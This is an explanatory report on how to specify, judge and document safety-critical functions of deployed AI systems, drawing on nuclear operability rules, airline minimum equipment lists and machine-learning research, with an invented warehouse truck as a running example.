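# Documenting the safety-critical functions of deployed AI systems

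## What a safety-critical function is and what its record has to show

Machines increasingly use artificial intelligence for tasks that affect people's physical safety. For example, a car may brake for a pedestrian its software detects in a camera image, or a nursing robot may carry a patient. The engineers and operators responsible for these machines need to state how well each task must be done, decide after a fault or a change whether the machine still meets that standard, and keep records that let someone else check that decision later. Nuclear plants and airlines have such procedures for conventional equipment. These procedures are harder to apply to software that learns from examples, because nobody has a complete written description of correct behaviour to check it against.

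A safety-critical function is something a system must do, or must not do, because failure can directly lead to serious harm. A similar definition appears in the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), whose current issue dates to September 2023 according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement. The standard applies the term to a function whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap" in one of the two highest severity categories. For people, those categories cover death, permanent disability, and injuries or illnesses that may put at least three people in hospital. Incorrect operation matters as much as failure to operate, since a brake can hurt somebody by engaging at the wrong moment as well as by not engaging.

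The department has a separate term, safety-critical item, for hardware or software that may contribute to a hazard of that severity. An item is something a mechanic can replace or a programmer can update, while a function is a result that several items, and often a person, produce together. The department's definition of a system likewise includes personnel and data as well as equipment.

### An invented example: fifty warehouse trucks

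Suppose that a company runs 50 trucks in a warehouse where people also walk. The company and the trucks are invented. Each truck has a driver, and a camera system that detects people and triggers emergency braking when the driver does not brake. The system has these parts:

- a camera that faces forward;
- a detection model, which is a neural network that marks people in each image;
- control software that works out whether the truck is about to hit a marked person and whether the driver is braking;
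- the brakes;
- a runtime monitor, meaning a separate check that runs during operation and signals when a function may no longer be reliable (on this truck, it checks the images for dirt, glare and blur);
- a warning lamp, and the driver who has to notice it.

Together they perform three functions.

| Function of the invented truck | Parts that perform it | How a failure can hurt someone |
|---|---|---|
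| Detect a person in the truck's path and brake if the driver does not | Camera, model, control software, brakes | The truck hits the person |
| Warn the driver when the camera is impaired | Runtime monitor, lamp, driver | The driver counts on braking that may not come |
| Avoid needless hard braking | Camera, model, control software, brakes | The load shifts or falls, or a truck behind collides |

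US regulators divide up the emergency braking of passenger cars in much the same way. The federal rule, the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, has one requirement to brake for pedestrians, which test engineers check with a mannequin. Another limits false activation. In the test, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to what manual braking would produce. A third requires the system to monitor continuously for its own malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to notify the driver. The rule does not cover warehouse trucks. It binds large carmakers from 1 September 2029, but the road safety agency NHTSA proposed on 24 November 2026 to move that to 2031. The agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's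 *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* notes that the proposal would also set separate test procedures for checking that a car detects a malfunction and alerts its driver.

Whether needless braking is dangerous enough to count as safety-critical depends on where it happens. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for US truck drivers, describes a federal investigation into certain Freightliner road trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle present. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its travel lane. The invented company counts needless stops as safety-critical because a pallet that falls during one can kill someone.

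As the table also shows, the model is the wrong unit to judge because it serves two conflicting functions. If engineers set it to report a person on weaker evidence, the truck will miss fewer people but brake unnecessarily more often. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, faced this trade-off when they built an open demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking in a simulator. The formula they used to choose among candidate models contained the essential trade-offs, and they advise project teams to agree on the formula beforehand. The whole truck is too large a unit because it also steers and holds its load, neither of which involves a camera.

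The consequences of a function's failure determine how demanding its requirement must be. For this purpose, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the controller between sensors and actuators as a black box, because its contents do not change the consequences. Speech recognition may need a strict safety level or none at all, depending on what people do with the output. The paper would normally set no safety level for an assistance system that a human can always override. The truck's emergency brake does not fit that exemption easily, because it acts only when the driver has not braked, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that emergency braking has to work faster than a human can react. The warning function, by contrast, cannot work without the driver.

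### Why one accuracy score does not settle it

Developers usually describe a detection model by scores such as precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds). These scores average over all the objects in a test set, so a person two metres ahead of the truck counts as much as one at the far end of the aisle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard measures for automated driving for treating many kinds of error alike, regardless of how dangerous they are.

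*EPSM* (2025), a paper that proposes a safety measure for the perception of automated vehicles, shows how much accuracy and safety scores can differ. Precision, recall and their combination all averaged above 0.95. The proposed safety score for the same task averaged about 0.7 and ranged from 0.02 to 1.00, because the detector missed highly critical objects in some scenes. The two kinds of score agreed in most scenarios, so accuracy is informative. The safety score is also the paper's own measure, not a count of collisions. But a safety judgment concerns the scenes where the scores disagree, which an average hides.

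Braband and Schäbe illustrate the same problem with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The usual summary statistics for the four sets agree to at least two decimal places, but on a graph one set follows a line, another follows a curve, and the fit of each of the other two depends on a single outlier. Braband and Schäbe conclude that classification errors need to be weighted by importance, which is difficult when the inputs are as complex as images.

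A better-weighted score would still not cover the rest of the truck. The model can mark a person correctly but too late, or the brakes can be worn. Borg and colleagues went beyond image tests to simulated braking partly because, as earlier research had argued, many safety violations do not show at the level of the model. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a score that penalises missed collision-relevant objects, but warns that the score does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, since it evaluates perception alone. The runtime monitor controls the truck's warning lamp, so no score for the detection model shows whether the lamp comes on.

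### Why nobody can write down the correct behaviour in full

For a conventional brake controller, an engineer can write rules that set the brake pressure for each pedal force. Nobody knows how to write such rules for recognising a person in an image. Developers instead collect images, mark the people in them, and adjust a neural network until its output largely matches the marks. The examples serve as the specification, a point Rueß and Burton make in more formal terms. They show whether someone crouching behind a pallet counts as a person only to the extent that they include such cases. The trained network may still get some of these examples wrong, and a slight change to an image can completely change its output.

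The other half of the difficulty is the system's surroundings. Rueß and Burton describe an open context, an environment that nobody can describe completely enough to specify the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as a wet floor, low sun or a reflective vest, already give more than a million combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from a rare coincidence of four factors, including a white truck and a brightly lit sky. Conditions also change after the designers have finished.

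Specifying safe behavior is easier for a system in a warehouse than for one on a street, because the warehouse operator can control the lighting, mark the walkways and keep the trucks indoors. Restricting what a system may do is one of the remedies that Rueß and Burton list. It narrows the gap between what people intend and what they have specified, but does not close it.

A truck with no broken part can still be dangerous. Borg and colleagues compare two standards that car engineers use. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 addresses hazards from the intended function itself, such as when perception is not good enough for the conditions even though every component works as designed.

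### Degraded and unsafe are different judgments

The common terms for how a system behaves after a fault are inconsistent. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that some publications used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full function after a fault, and others for one that keeps only a core part of that function until it reaches a defined state. They base their own taxonomy on definitions of a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and nominal performance, which is what people can expect of the system when it has no fault.

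| Term | Fault present? | Function | Performance | Safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Continues | Nominal or better | Yes |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues | Nominal or better | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues | Below nominal | Yes |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops, in a well-defined condition | None | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | May continue or stop | Any | No |

In their notation, *o*(*f*) describes the system under a combination of faults *f*. It equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. A system is fail-degraded when *o*(*f*) = 1 and its available performance *p*ₐ(*f*) is lower than its nominal performance *p*ₙₒₘ.

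A system is "degraded" when compared with its nominal performance and "unsafe" when compared with acceptable risk. An engine in limp-home mode, which lets a driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is degraded but safe. The paper's longer example is a steering system in which two electric motors move the steering rack. After a fault, motor A stops producing torque. The steering is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full torque range that the vehicle requires, fail-degraded if B supplies less but enough to steer safely, and fail-unsafe if B supplies too little for safe steering. Motor A is fail-safe in all three cases, so classifying that motor alone does little to show whether the car can still be steered safely.

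Suppose dirt on the invented truck's lens shortens the distance at which the model detects people. At full speed the truck may no longer stop in time, which is fail-unsafe. Under a lower speed limit the shorter distance may be enough, and the truck is fail-degraded. If the truck stops and stays stopped where it endangers nobody, it is fail-safe. Switching off the camera system while the truck keeps driving is not by itself fail-safe, because whether stopping a component leads to a safe state depends on the systems and people around it.

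The taxonomy has limits that matter for learned systems. A label holds only for a particular combination of faults, and a single combination that the designers have not covered invalidates it for the whole system. Stolte and colleagues also assume that the specification is sufficient and that a fault-free system is always safe, but this is in doubt for a learned function. They question whether engineers can divide a complex system's problems into distinct faults, since dirt, for example, builds up gradually. It is therefore useful to start an inquiry with a broader term, "degraded condition", which means any change in the system, its inputs or its surroundings that may reduce its ability to perform a function. New work clothes in a colour missing from the training images would be a degraded condition, even though no part of the truck is faulty.

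### What the people responsible have to do, and to write down

Somebody must first set the performance criterion: a testable statement of how well the function must be performed, under which conditions, and with what confidence this must be shown. Without one, an argument about a dirty lens has nothing to refer to except nominal performance, which may be stricter than safety needs or, for a learned function, too lax. When a degraded condition appears, someone has to judge whether the function still meets the criterion. The result is a determination, a dated decision by a named person. It may come with a compensatory measure, such as a lower speed limit, that keeps the risk acceptable until a repair. The remaining task is to record all this in a function record, one file for each function, which has to show:

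- the function in a sentence, with the parts, software versions and people that perform it;
- the operating conditions, meaning the stated circumstances in which it has to work;
- the criterion, and the reasons for its level;
- the evidence, including results that count against the function;
- every determination, with the degraded condition that prompted it and the reasoning;
- restrictions and compensatory measures in force, and what will end them;
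- the limits of validity, meaning the changes after which earlier evidence no longer applies.

The Department of Defense's standard provides precedents for much of this. It requires programmes to log each hazard, the measures against it, the verification of those measures and the formal acceptance of the remaining risk. Programmes must also keep a record of the system configuration on which each acceptance was based for the life of the system. If use shows that a risk is higher or lower than expected, the responsible authority must decide again whether to accept it.

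A function record is narrower than a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for one learned component in deliberately minimal operating conditions, and the result was still large. The method they followed calls for 34 separate pieces of documentation. A shift supervisor dealing with a dirty lens needs a shorter record that points to the full argument.

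The invented company would keep three records for its camera system. The dirty lens would require a determination in each, and the answers could differ. The warning function may be working perfectly, since the lamp is on. Braking for people may meet its criterion only below a certain speed. Needless braking may have become rarer or more frequent, depending on whether the model tends to miss smudged shapes or mistake them for people. The company has to leave that question open in the record until someone tests it.

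## How nuclear plants and airlines decide whether degraded equipment may stay in use

Before anyone has fully investigated the problem, the company with the dirty lens has to decide whether its trucks may keep running. Nuclear plants and airlines face the same decision whenever their staff find damaged equipment. Nuclear plants judge each case as it comes up, while airlines settle most cases beforehand with a list of items that may be out of order when a plane departs.

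The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US nuclear plants. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), chapter 0326 of its inspection manual, explains how inspectors should review a plant's decisions about degraded equipment. The plants remain responsible for those decisions. The 2019 text is still current according to the manual's table of contents, which NRC (2026) last updated on 28 August.

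### From a fault to a decision

A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and set limiting conditions for operation. NRC's *Operability Guidance* defines such a condition as the lowest functional capability or performance level that safe operation requires. If a plant does not meet one, its operator must shut down the reactor or take the remedial action that the specifications permit.

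Equipment is operable when it can perform its specified safety function and when everything it needs for that function, such as power, cooling and lubrication, can do its part too. A sound pump with no cooling water may therefore be inoperable. The decision about a fault takes these steps:

1. Somebody finds a condition. Operators look for problems on their rounds and in log readings, alarms and periodic tests. Others come to light through design reviews or notices from suppliers.
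2. The plant assesses what the condition does to the safety function, using what its staff know at the time. For a minor matter the result may be a log entry or a ticked box.
3. The presumption of operability holds or is lost. Under this rule, equipment that a senior operator has declared operable is taken to remain so until contrary evidence appears. A question or a concern is not enough to end the presumption. It ends when the condition has a substantive effect on the function, or would have one during an accident.
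4. If the presumption is lost, the plant needs a further basis for relying on the equipment, and it makes an operability determination. The equipment may still turn out to be operable. If it has plainly failed, for example because it has no power or did not pass a required test, the plant skips this step and declares it inoperable.
5. A licensed senior reactor operator on the current shift decides. Engineers may prepare the analysis, but this operator has to approve it.

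The NRC illustrates the third step with an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power when the normal supply fails. A test shows a raised bearing temperature, and the senior operator judges that the presumption still holds. To change the generator's status, an inspector who disagrees needs credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the plant considered, such as a temperature trend that nobody had noticed or a limit in the manufacturer's manual that is lower than the alarm setting.

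### How sure the operator has to be

The standard of proof is reasonable assurance, which the NRC describes as a high degree of confidence short of absolute assurance. Equipment can remain operable even if a failure has become more likely, as long as there is still a high degree of confidence in it. The guidance does not define "high" as a percentage.

Under the guidance, equipment that the specifications require at the time is either operable or inoperable, with no indeterminate state, so a plant cannot label a pump "under review" and keep relying on it for weeks. The operator may decide on limited information if it is enough for reasonable assurance. If the plant later learns something that overturns the decision, it should declare the equipment inoperable. An earlier edition of the chapter, NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality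 or Safety* (2015), also warned plants against presuming operability based on an unfinished analysis.

The operator has to consider whether equipment can perform its function for its whole mission time, the period that the plant's design requires. The 2015 edition gives the example of a diesel generator that passes its monthly test, which runs for a few hours. Vibration data from a bearing could still show that the generator would not last its 30-day mission time. It might pass several more monthly tests, but the plant should assess its operability at once, even though no rule required anyone to record the vibration.

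Operability also differs from availability and reliability. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, defines availability by the time equipment has not been out of service, and unreliability as the probability that it fails when called upon. After maintenance, many plants count a diesel generator as available once workers have removed their tags, but it is not operable until it passes its test.

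### Evidence that does not count

A determination assumes that the accident happens. An operator cannot argue that a pump with weak supports is operable because a strong earthquake is unlikely, since the likelihood of an earthquake doesn't affect whether the pump would work during one. The NRC does accept the use of such probabilities to help decide how quickly the plant should act.

Other rules prevent staff from choosing evidence to fit the answer they want. After a failed test, staff should find and correct the cause before they continue testing. Repeating the test until the equipment passes does not establish that it is operable. If test data look odd and nothing clearly explains them, staff must attribute the anomaly to the pump or valve under test, not to the measuring instrument. They may recalibrate the instrument and test again, but only after declaring the equipment inoperable.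 If the instrument is obviously malfunctioning during the test, however, staff can stop and fix it without first making that declaration.

Plants should preferably test equipment under the conditions in which it must work. When that would be unsafe, they set the pass mark by extrapolating from the test conditions to the real ones. They may use newer, more realistic calculation methods than the original design did, but they need to compare the results with those of the original method to make sure the new one does not overstate performance. Another plant's approval to use a method is not enough to justify using it.

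The guidance also covers faults that engineers cannot see directly. If an internal part has failed at another plant, engineers first check their own equipment for the indirect effects such a failure would cause, and the absence of those effects can support continued operability. If the failure would cause no observable effects, they can compare the equipment's running hours, operating cycles, maintenance and failure history with those of similar equipment elsewhere.

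### Compensatory measures and manual action

A nuclear plant may use a compensatory measure, such as a temporary restriction or a substitute, to support operable equipment, to monitor it closely enough to act before it becomes inoperable, or to make inoperable equipment operable again. The NRC wants these measures to be simple and documented, with little effect on the operators. If a measure changes the plant or its procedures, the plant must also check how the change affects everything else. Such a check would be useful in the invented warehouse, where a lower speed limit gives the braking system more time but may lead drivers to take shortcuts through walkways.

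In 2015 the NRC wrote that it expected plants to resolve a condition faster if the equipment was operable only because of a compensatory measure. Dependence on the measure suggests that the degradation is more serious.

The strictest rules apply when a person takes over from an automatic system. If the system keeps the reactor within its safety limits, which protect against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity, the plant may not count it as operable on the grounds that somebody could do the same thing by hand. For other functions, the plant has to show that it has enough staff and that a person can recognise the signal, reach the controls and act in time despite hazards such as heat or smoke. It needs written procedures and trained people before the manual action replaces the automatic one, and the replacement should end promptly once the automatic action works again.

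For the hypothetical truck, telling drivers to be more careful would fail this test. The emergency brake acts only when the driver has not braked, so the driver cannot substitute for it. A person who walks in front of the truck and clears the way could possibly substitute for the brake.

### What a determination contains

The NRC lists six possible elements of a determination. The table applies them to the generator with the vibrating bearing.

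| Element | Question about the generator |
|---|---|
| Affected equipment | Which generator and which bearing have the problem? |
| Extent of the condition | Do the plant's other generators have the same bearing or the same wear? |
| Requirements in the licence documents | How long must the generator run, and at what load? |
| Specified safety function | Which safety equipment needs its power when the normal supply fails? |
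| Effect of the condition on the function | How long will the bearing last under load? |
| Conclusion and its basis | Is there reasonable assurance that the generator will run for 30 days, on what evidence, and with which compensatory measures? |

The evidence may come from analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience, engineering judgment or a combination. The written account is adequate if someone who knows the technical field can understand the basis for the decision, because others may later have to review it independently. Its length can therefore vary. In 2015 the NRC accepted a statement of the assumptions for a simple condition but thought a complex condition might need detailed calculations.

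### How the guidance changed between 1991 and 2019

The NRC sent plants two documents, one on degraded conditions and one on operability, because its own staff had been applying earlier guidance in different ways (NRC, 1991). The first defined a degraded condition as one involving any loss of quality or functional capability. It also described the justification for continued operation, a separate document in which a plant could ask permission to run in a way that its licence prohibited. In that justification, the plant could cite the probability that the safety function would be needed, an argument that today's guidance excludes from operability decisions.

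NRC (2005) merged the two documents after public workshops and meetings with an industry task force. The guidance was written for inspectors, but many plants had used it to develop their own procedures. By 2015 the process had two stages. An operator made an immediate determination using the best information available. If that needed confirmation, engineers made a prompt determination, often within 24 hours. Equipment that passed despite its fault had the status "operable but degraded or nonconforming", and the plant was to regularly review the basis for running it until it was repaired.

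The agency completely rewrote the chapter in 2019. According to NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019), the rewrite removed the immediate and prompt determinations and all material on the plants' corrective action programmes. The name of the standard of proof changed from "reasonable expectation" to "reasonable assurance", although both versions call for a high degree of confidence. The six elements that a determination "should include" under the 2015 version became possible elements.

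The main change is in when a plant must make an operability determination. In 2015, it had to make one whenever a degraded condition called operability into question. Since 2019, the plant first judges whether the effect is substantive, and if it is not, the equipment is still presumed operable and no determination is needed. This saves work on trivial defects, but more now depends on that first judgment, and the NRC acknowledges that a plant may or may not formally document the basis for it. An experienced operator can often recognise a trivial defect in equipment whose failures engineers understand well, but small changes in a learned function can have large effects. The basis for a similar judgment about a learned function should therefore be documented.

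### How inspectors check, and how determinations go wrong

NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), in effect since 1 July, requires inspectors to review a sample of each plant's operability determinations and similar assessments of equipment outside the technical specifications. The yearly minimum is 13 reviews at a site with one reactor, 17 at most sites with two and 20 at a site with three. The previous edition, in effect from 1 January, required 15 at sites with one reactor and 19 at sites with two. The agency replaced the two dropped reviews with a new requirement to review two modifications per site, and kept the total hours unchanged. At a one-reactor site, inspectors have 87 to 113 hours for 15 to 21 reviews, or between five and six hours each.

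The inspectors choose the cases that matter most for risk. They also look for conditions for which the plant should have made a determination but did not. Existing determinations, however well written, would not show these omissions, so the inspectors read shift logs, urgent work orders and lists of postponed modifications.

The guidance indicates which mistakes concern the agency. A plant may consider only the most obvious symptom or rely on an overly favourable assumption. It may treat a test of a few hours as proof that equipment can perform a function for weeks, or overlook the same defect in similar equipment. A documented compensatory measure may not work, or a second fault elsewhere in the plant may defeat it. An NRC checklist for reviewing evaluations similarly includes questions about mission time, reliance on testing and the obvious extent of the condition.

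None of these documents gives a rate for such mistakes. The inspection results could not easily supply one either, because inspectors select cases by risk, so the share of faulty determinations in their sample may differ from the share among all determinations. A company that wants to know how often its own determinations are wrong should also review a random sample of them.

### Airlines settle most cases in advance

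Before each flight, an airline can consult its minimum equipment list to see which items may be inoperative at departure and under what restrictions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each aircraft type. Each airline then writes its own list, which the FAA must also approve. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient.

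An entry gives the number of units installed, the number that must work, and any conditions. It may include a maintenance task, such as securing a valve closed, or a crew procedure. A common example is the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity and air on the ground. An aircraft can usually leave with this unit broken if the flight does not depend on it.

The list also limits how long a repair can wait. Operators must repair category B items within three calendar days, category C items within ten and category D items within 120, not counting the day the fault was recorded. Each category A entry sets its own limit. Section 121.628 of the US aviation regulations prohibits the list from including equipment that the certification rules require and that is essential for safe operation in all conditions. Any item that matters for airworthiness and is not on the list must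 work.

| | Nuclear operability determination | Airline minimum equipment list |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the judgment | After a condition appears | Mostly before, when the FAA approves the list |
| People who judge | Senior operator on shift, with engineers | Manufacturer, airline and FAA; mechanics and crew apply the result |
| Known broken equipment | Inoperable; the technical specifications set the response | May stay broken if the list permits it |
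| Time limit | Depends on the specifications and on safety significance | Fixed for each item |
| Unforeseen fault | The operator assesses its effect | The aircraft normally waits for a repair |

The airline method takes the decision away from people who are under pressure to depart on time. It also makes decisions consistent, because crews with the same broken item follow the same entry. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee each fault and describe it as an item that either works or does not. Two permitted faults may also be dangerous together, so the captain still has to consider how they interact and can refuse the aircraft.

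### What carries over to a learned function

Several nuclear rules need little adaptation. The invented company could require a yes or no from a named person on each shift, and an account that a knowledgeable colleague can follow. It could forbid arguing that a truck's braking is good enough because few people use an aisle. If the detection model fails a test on images of people in dark clothing, engineers should not keep drawing new sets of images until the model passes. They should attribute an unexplained failure to the model until they show that the test images or their labels caused it.

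A minimum equipment list would suit the ordinary parts around the model. The company could decide beforehand whether a truck with a broken warning lamp may finish its shift at walking speed or must not move, and set similar rules for a failed runtime monitor or worn brakes. The list would not help with a model that has begun to fail to detect people in new work clothes, because a mechanic would have no broken item to look up.

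The nuclear procedure handles unforeseen faults better, but it depends on plant documents that state what each piece of equipment must do. For a pump or valve, they may give a flow rate or a closing time, which staff can measure. Nobody has such a description of every person a truck might meet. A pump in good condition is also expected to deliver its flow each time, whereas even an undamaged detection model will miss some people. The company therefore can't usefully answer whether the model can perform its function until it has set a tolerable failure rate.

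Nuclear engineers can often predict what a defect will do. The NRC allows a plant to keep a leaking heat exchanger tube in service if engineers assess how the damage will grow and how long it will take to reach a limit. Staff must also monitor the leak, at least daily until the evaluation is complete. The warehouse's engineers have no comparable way to calculate how a smear on the lens affects a neural network. They would have to smear lenses, or simulate smears, and measure the result. Their decision would therefore rest more on experiments and less on the "analysis" and "engineering judgment" that a nuclear determination can be based on.

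The procedure also relies on a component staying much the same between tests, apart from wear that engineers know to look for. A model can perform worse because something outside it has changed, such as the lighting. Nuclear plants face a mild form of this problem. Some equipment needs ventilation in summer but not in winter, and the plant should periodically review its reasons for treating the ventilation as unnecessary. The relevant influence in that case is temperature, which a thermometer can measure, whereas nobody can list all the influences on a model that uses a camera.

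### Should a deployed AI system be presumed operable?

One argument for a presumption is that without it, the company would have to prove on every shift that each truck detects people, and a single complaint could stop all 50 trucks. Managers might respond by switching off the camera systems and letting the trucks drive without emergency braking, which could be more dangerous than keeping an imperfect system.

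Unlike a pump, software also does not wear out. A fixed model on unchanged hardware will normally produce the same output for the same image next year, so if good evidence supported it at the start, that evidence still applies to the same inputs. The nuclear presumption starts only when a responsible person makes a declaration. Periodic tests then support it, and evidence of a substantive problem ends it.

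Against this, the presumption depends on contrary evidence appearing when something is wrong. A failing pump may leak, vibrate or run hot. A model that overlooks a person gives no sign of it, and if the driver brakes in time, nobody may ever know. How much a quiet month is worth depends on the chance that a problem would have come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before the month begins, that the function is degraded, and *d* the probability that a degraded function would produce a report during the month. If a sound function never produces such a report, the probability that the function is degraded after a month without reports is

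*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With an illustrative *p* of 10%, a silent month lowers the probability to about 1% if *d* is 90%, but only to about 9% if *d* is 10%. In the second case, the company has learned almost nothing. For many learned functions in ordinary use, *d* is probably closer to 10% unless somebody deliberately looks for misses.

The objection about copies is also serious. All 50 invented trucks run the same model, so a weakness in one is a weakness in all. Updates are a further problem because a new version may have different weaknesses even if its average score is better, and a company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider has changed it. The better precedent here is the nuclear practice after maintenance, where a diesel generator does not count as operable until it has passed its test.

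These objections rule out a presumption copied directly from nuclear practice, but the company could adopt a narrower one. Once a test programme has shown that a particular version of the system meets its criterion within stated operating conditions, the company could presume that it still does. It would have to raise *d* by looking for misses, for example by driving trucks towards a dummy at fixed intervals and by checking recordings in which the driver braked but the model had marked nobody. The presumption should lapse when the model, the camera or the operating conditions change, without debate about whether the effect is substantive. It should also lapse for all 50 trucks when one of them misses a person for a reason that the others may share.

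## Writing performance criteria for behaviour that is not fully specified

Before the hypothetical warehouse company can judge the effect of a dirty lens, it needs a performance criterion for detecting people and braking. At first it has only a collection of labelled images and the intention that no truck should hit anyone. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They attribute this gap to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity, and the fact that machines now make decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement.

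Part of the gap arises because ordinary words are imprecise. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey of earlier research, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) describe "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. The people who label training images each apply their own idea of it. In one experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average their second labels matched only 81% of their first. A person in full view in an aisle is probably easier to label consistently than a web page, but a written rule would mostly have to settle doubtful cases, such as a pair of legs visible under a shelf.

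### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Even perfect labels would not determine how a model arrives at its answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Developers usually test a model on images drawn at random from the same source as the training images. This test cannot distinguish between two models that agree on these images but would disagree on others.

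To measure the effect, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The researchers then compared the copies on ordinary test images and on ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark of artificially altered versions of the same images. The table gives results for the benchmark's strongest alterations.

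| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A model's rank on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on altered ones. Pixelation cut each copy's accuracy by more than half, so most of the loss was common to all 50 copies and the seed explains only part of the problem. Still, a developer who had trained one copy and seen it score about 76% on ordinary images could not have known whether it was among the better or the worse copies on pixelated ones.

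D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in ten models that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The models differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from skin photographs was weaker, because chance could explain most of the differences between models across skin types. The researchers call these results exploratory.

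They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data. If doctors have marked suspicious moles with surgical ink, a model trained on their photographs will learn to rely on the ink, and retraining it on the same photographs will not help. When a process is underspecified, the data allow a good solution, but each training run may or may not find it. The truck's engineers would collect different images to address the first problem and run extra tests on every newly trained version to address the second.

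Later work has measured how often similarly accurate models give different predictions for the same case. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained 500 decision trees on data about reoffending by US defendants. The trees' predictions differed on about 48% of the cases, a share that is high partly because a case counted even if only one tree differed from the rest. In other experiments, the researchers found that predictions differed more when they also varied the training data than when they varied only the seeds and settings. An experiment that changes only the seed may therefore understate how much a retrained model can differ from its predecessor.

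Agreement between models is limited reassurance, because they may agree for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that give the same answer to the same input but appear to rely on different features. It notes that its comparison cannot prove that the models work differently inside. One version of the truck's model might recognise people by their outline and another by their reflective vests. The two would score equally in tests where everyone wore a vest, but the second could miss a person without one.

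D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for the required behaviour. They call a statement of what a model should do a "contract" if a suitable test can prove the statement wrong. A performance criterion has the same purpose for a whole function.

### Ways to specify without a complete rule

In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that fully specifying a learned component is impractical and that partial specification is a viable alternative. In a partial specification, engineers state some requirements precisely and leave room for uncertainty in the rest. Shahbeigi and Hawkins add that it is hard to define how much specification is enough. The company can combine several kinds of statement, each with a different weakness.

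A performance criterion can begin by stating the operating conditions. If trucks must stay indoors and below a certain speed, testers can ignore many situations and know which ones to sample. But any description of conditions contains assumptions that its writers have not noticed. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a system that detects workers with an infrared camera. It works only if the camera can pick up body heat through workers' clothing, so the operator may have to restrict what they wear. A person or a system must also detect when a truck has left its stated conditions.

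A property that must always hold can cover an unlimited number of situations. Rueß and Burton write the property for emergency braking as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of states known to be safe. In words, braking that starts from one of these states must also end in one. For the truck, a simple version requires that it can always stop within the distance at which the system detects people:

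*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Here *v* is the truck's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration and *d* the detection distance. Engineers can check the control software against this inequality at every speed without listing individual scenes. But *d* depends on the model, so they cannot calculate it in the same way. If the model fails to detect someone, the truck can hit that person even though the software satisfies the inequality in the engineers' calculations.

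Some criteria compare the model's outputs on two inputs. For example, if the model marks a person in a blue jacket, it should also mark the same person in a green one. Engineers can test this without defining "person". The test reveals dependence on irrelevant features, but a model that never marks anybody would pass it, so it is useful only alongside a requirement to find people.

Engineers can also use competent human performance as the standard. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal for automated driving under which software should still detect an object in a distorted image if a human driver could. This standard covers cases that nobody listed beforehand. However, people differ, and a typical driver would be too lenient a standard for the truck's emergency brake, which exists because drivers occasionally fail to notice someone. A model with the same average score as human drivers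 is also not necessarily as safe, since it may miss people whom any driver would see.

A numerical limit derived from the hazard makes the tolerated harm explicit. The company can then accept an imperfect model and still reject one that tests show exceeds the limit. But the limit is only as good as the estimates used to derive it, and models may be unable to meet it. Adler and Klaes noted in 2022 that the highest safety level in conventional standards requires a failure probability of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per demand, while models for common classification tasks had error rates of one in ten to one in a thousand.

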